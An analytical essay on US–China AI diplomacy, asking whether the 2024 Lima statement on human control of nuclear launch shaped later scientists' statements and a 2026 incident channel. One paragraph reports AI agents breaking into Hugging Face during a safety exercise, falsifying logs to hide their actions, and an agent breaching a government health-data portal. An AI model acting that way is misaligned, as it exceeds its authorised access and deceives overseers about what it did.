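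The scientists' later work suggests that little had changed. Bengio, Yao and Zhang are the first three people named in Tsinghua's account of the London meeting, which took place seven months after the Global Call. Neither the meeting's statement nor the second Singapore agenda, published a month later, mentions nuclear launch. The same people can evidently support a campaign whose organisers want limits on military AI, then leave the subject out of a scientific statement. This fits the earlier evidence that a meeting's purpose matters more than its attendees' views.

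The 2024 Lima statement did give the Global Call's organisers an answer to the obvious objection that the United States and China would never agree to international rules for AI, because it was an example of a rule both countries had agreed to.

Military AI has stayed on this campaign's agenda. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) has seven sections on specific risks, including one on lethal autonomous weapons and military escalation and another on loss of control. None is devoted to nuclear command, although it could come under military escalation.

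### Lonergan's case for confidence-building measures

The official incident channel of September 2026 may do more to bring the two agendas together than a statement of principle could. Lonergan regards the channel as a confidence-building measure and argues that it and the accompanying dialogue wouldn't slow either country's AI development or change which is ahead, so neither would have to give up an advantage. But they could make each side's behaviour easier to understand and reduce the risk that an accident leads to war.

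Lonergan thinks both governments face a trade-off. AI could help their armed forces with everything from intelligence and targeting to office work, and each wants to stay ahead. But both worry about AI's influence on nuclear decisions, and China also worries about threats to the Communist Party's rule. Even if neither country lets a machine decide to launch, Lonergan sees new risks as AI enters military decision-making. She draws on American and Soviet experience with confidence-building measures, but says that relations with China and the nature of AI present new problems and opportunities.

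By her standard, incident notification is a more realistic start than limits on what either country may build. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren similarly recommend a standing dialogue modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, through which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last when they are regular, keep to a narrow subject and offer both sides something useful.

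A channel can still fail when it is most needed. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military didn't connect the call. Kimmel also cites a 2015 agreement against stealing trade secrets by hacking, which depended on proving a government's intent when neither country trusted the other to judge it. He would begin with one or two narrow topics, and gives nuclear command in 2024 as an example.

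The channel would need people from both groups of experts. Suppose a Chinese warning model mistakes an American satellite launch for a missile. Engineers would have to work out why the model failed, and officers would have to judge what to tell Washington and how quickly. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies and universities have most of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the power to manage a crisis. She suggests starting with designated emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

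The US and Chinese governments may need to collect warnings at home before they can exchange them. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Such rules would apply mainly to companies, so a military could still keep its own accidents secret.

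### Other explanations for the change

Trump took office two months after Lima, and his administration has influenced recent lists more than the 2024 statement has. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Bessent said in May 2026 that the new talks would aim to keep powerful models from reaching non-state actors. Xiao observed that Beijing hadn't published a clear agenda, which left the United States to shape many of the proposed topics. Experts who want to influence officials have good reason to write about what those officials plan to discuss. Xiao mentions the Biden administration's talks in Geneva but not Lima, so reluctance to praise Biden doesn't seem to explain the omission.

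Armies' growing use of general-purpose models is another possible cause. It gives AI scientists a reason, unrelated to the Lima statement, to write about war, and Simmons-Edler, Fujimoto and their co-authors have made that case. But it hasn't yet changed the consensus documents either.

The security incidents of 2026 probably had a larger effect on the official talks. In July, AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. VOA cites reports that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health-data portal. Two months after the Hugging Face attack, Trump and Xi approved their incident channel.

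But the interest in cyber risks predates those incidents. Hass and Edelman recorded their podcast before the Hugging Face attack, and Xiao was already writing about cyberattacks in May. That month a Chinese foreign-policy think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, cited Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that AI capabilities were advancing rapidly. More capable models, and officials' worries about who might obtain them, seem to explain the new emphasis better than the Lima statement does.

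On the available evidence, the statement narrowed the split only slightly. It helped security experts propose further steps on nuclear command, and it gave the organisers of the Global Call a precedent. It had no visible effect on the common text that scientists negotiated themselves.

### What drafts and interviews could reveal

Dated drafts of the Global Call's FAQ would help most in showing whether the 2024 Lima statement inspired its nuclear example. It probably did if the example first appeared together with the reference to the US–China agreement. If the organisers added the reference later, the statement only supported a choice they had already made for other reasons.

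Notes from the IDAIS meetings in Shanghai and London might show whether anyone proposed a sentence on nuclear launch. If someone did and other participants or a host objected, the subject was still sensitive despite the Lima statement. If nobody did, the scientists more likely thought the subject lay outside the meetings' purpose.

Agendas from the Brookings–Tsinghua rounds could show whether the teams spent less time on nuclear command after November 2024, and what replaced it. Interviews could add the participants' reasons, though people who worked on a dialogue for years may overestimate its influence, or the influence of a statement they had hoped for. Scientists who signed both the Global Call and the London statement would be easier to question. An interviewer could ask whether they had read the FAQ before signing, and whether they would have accepted its first example in London.
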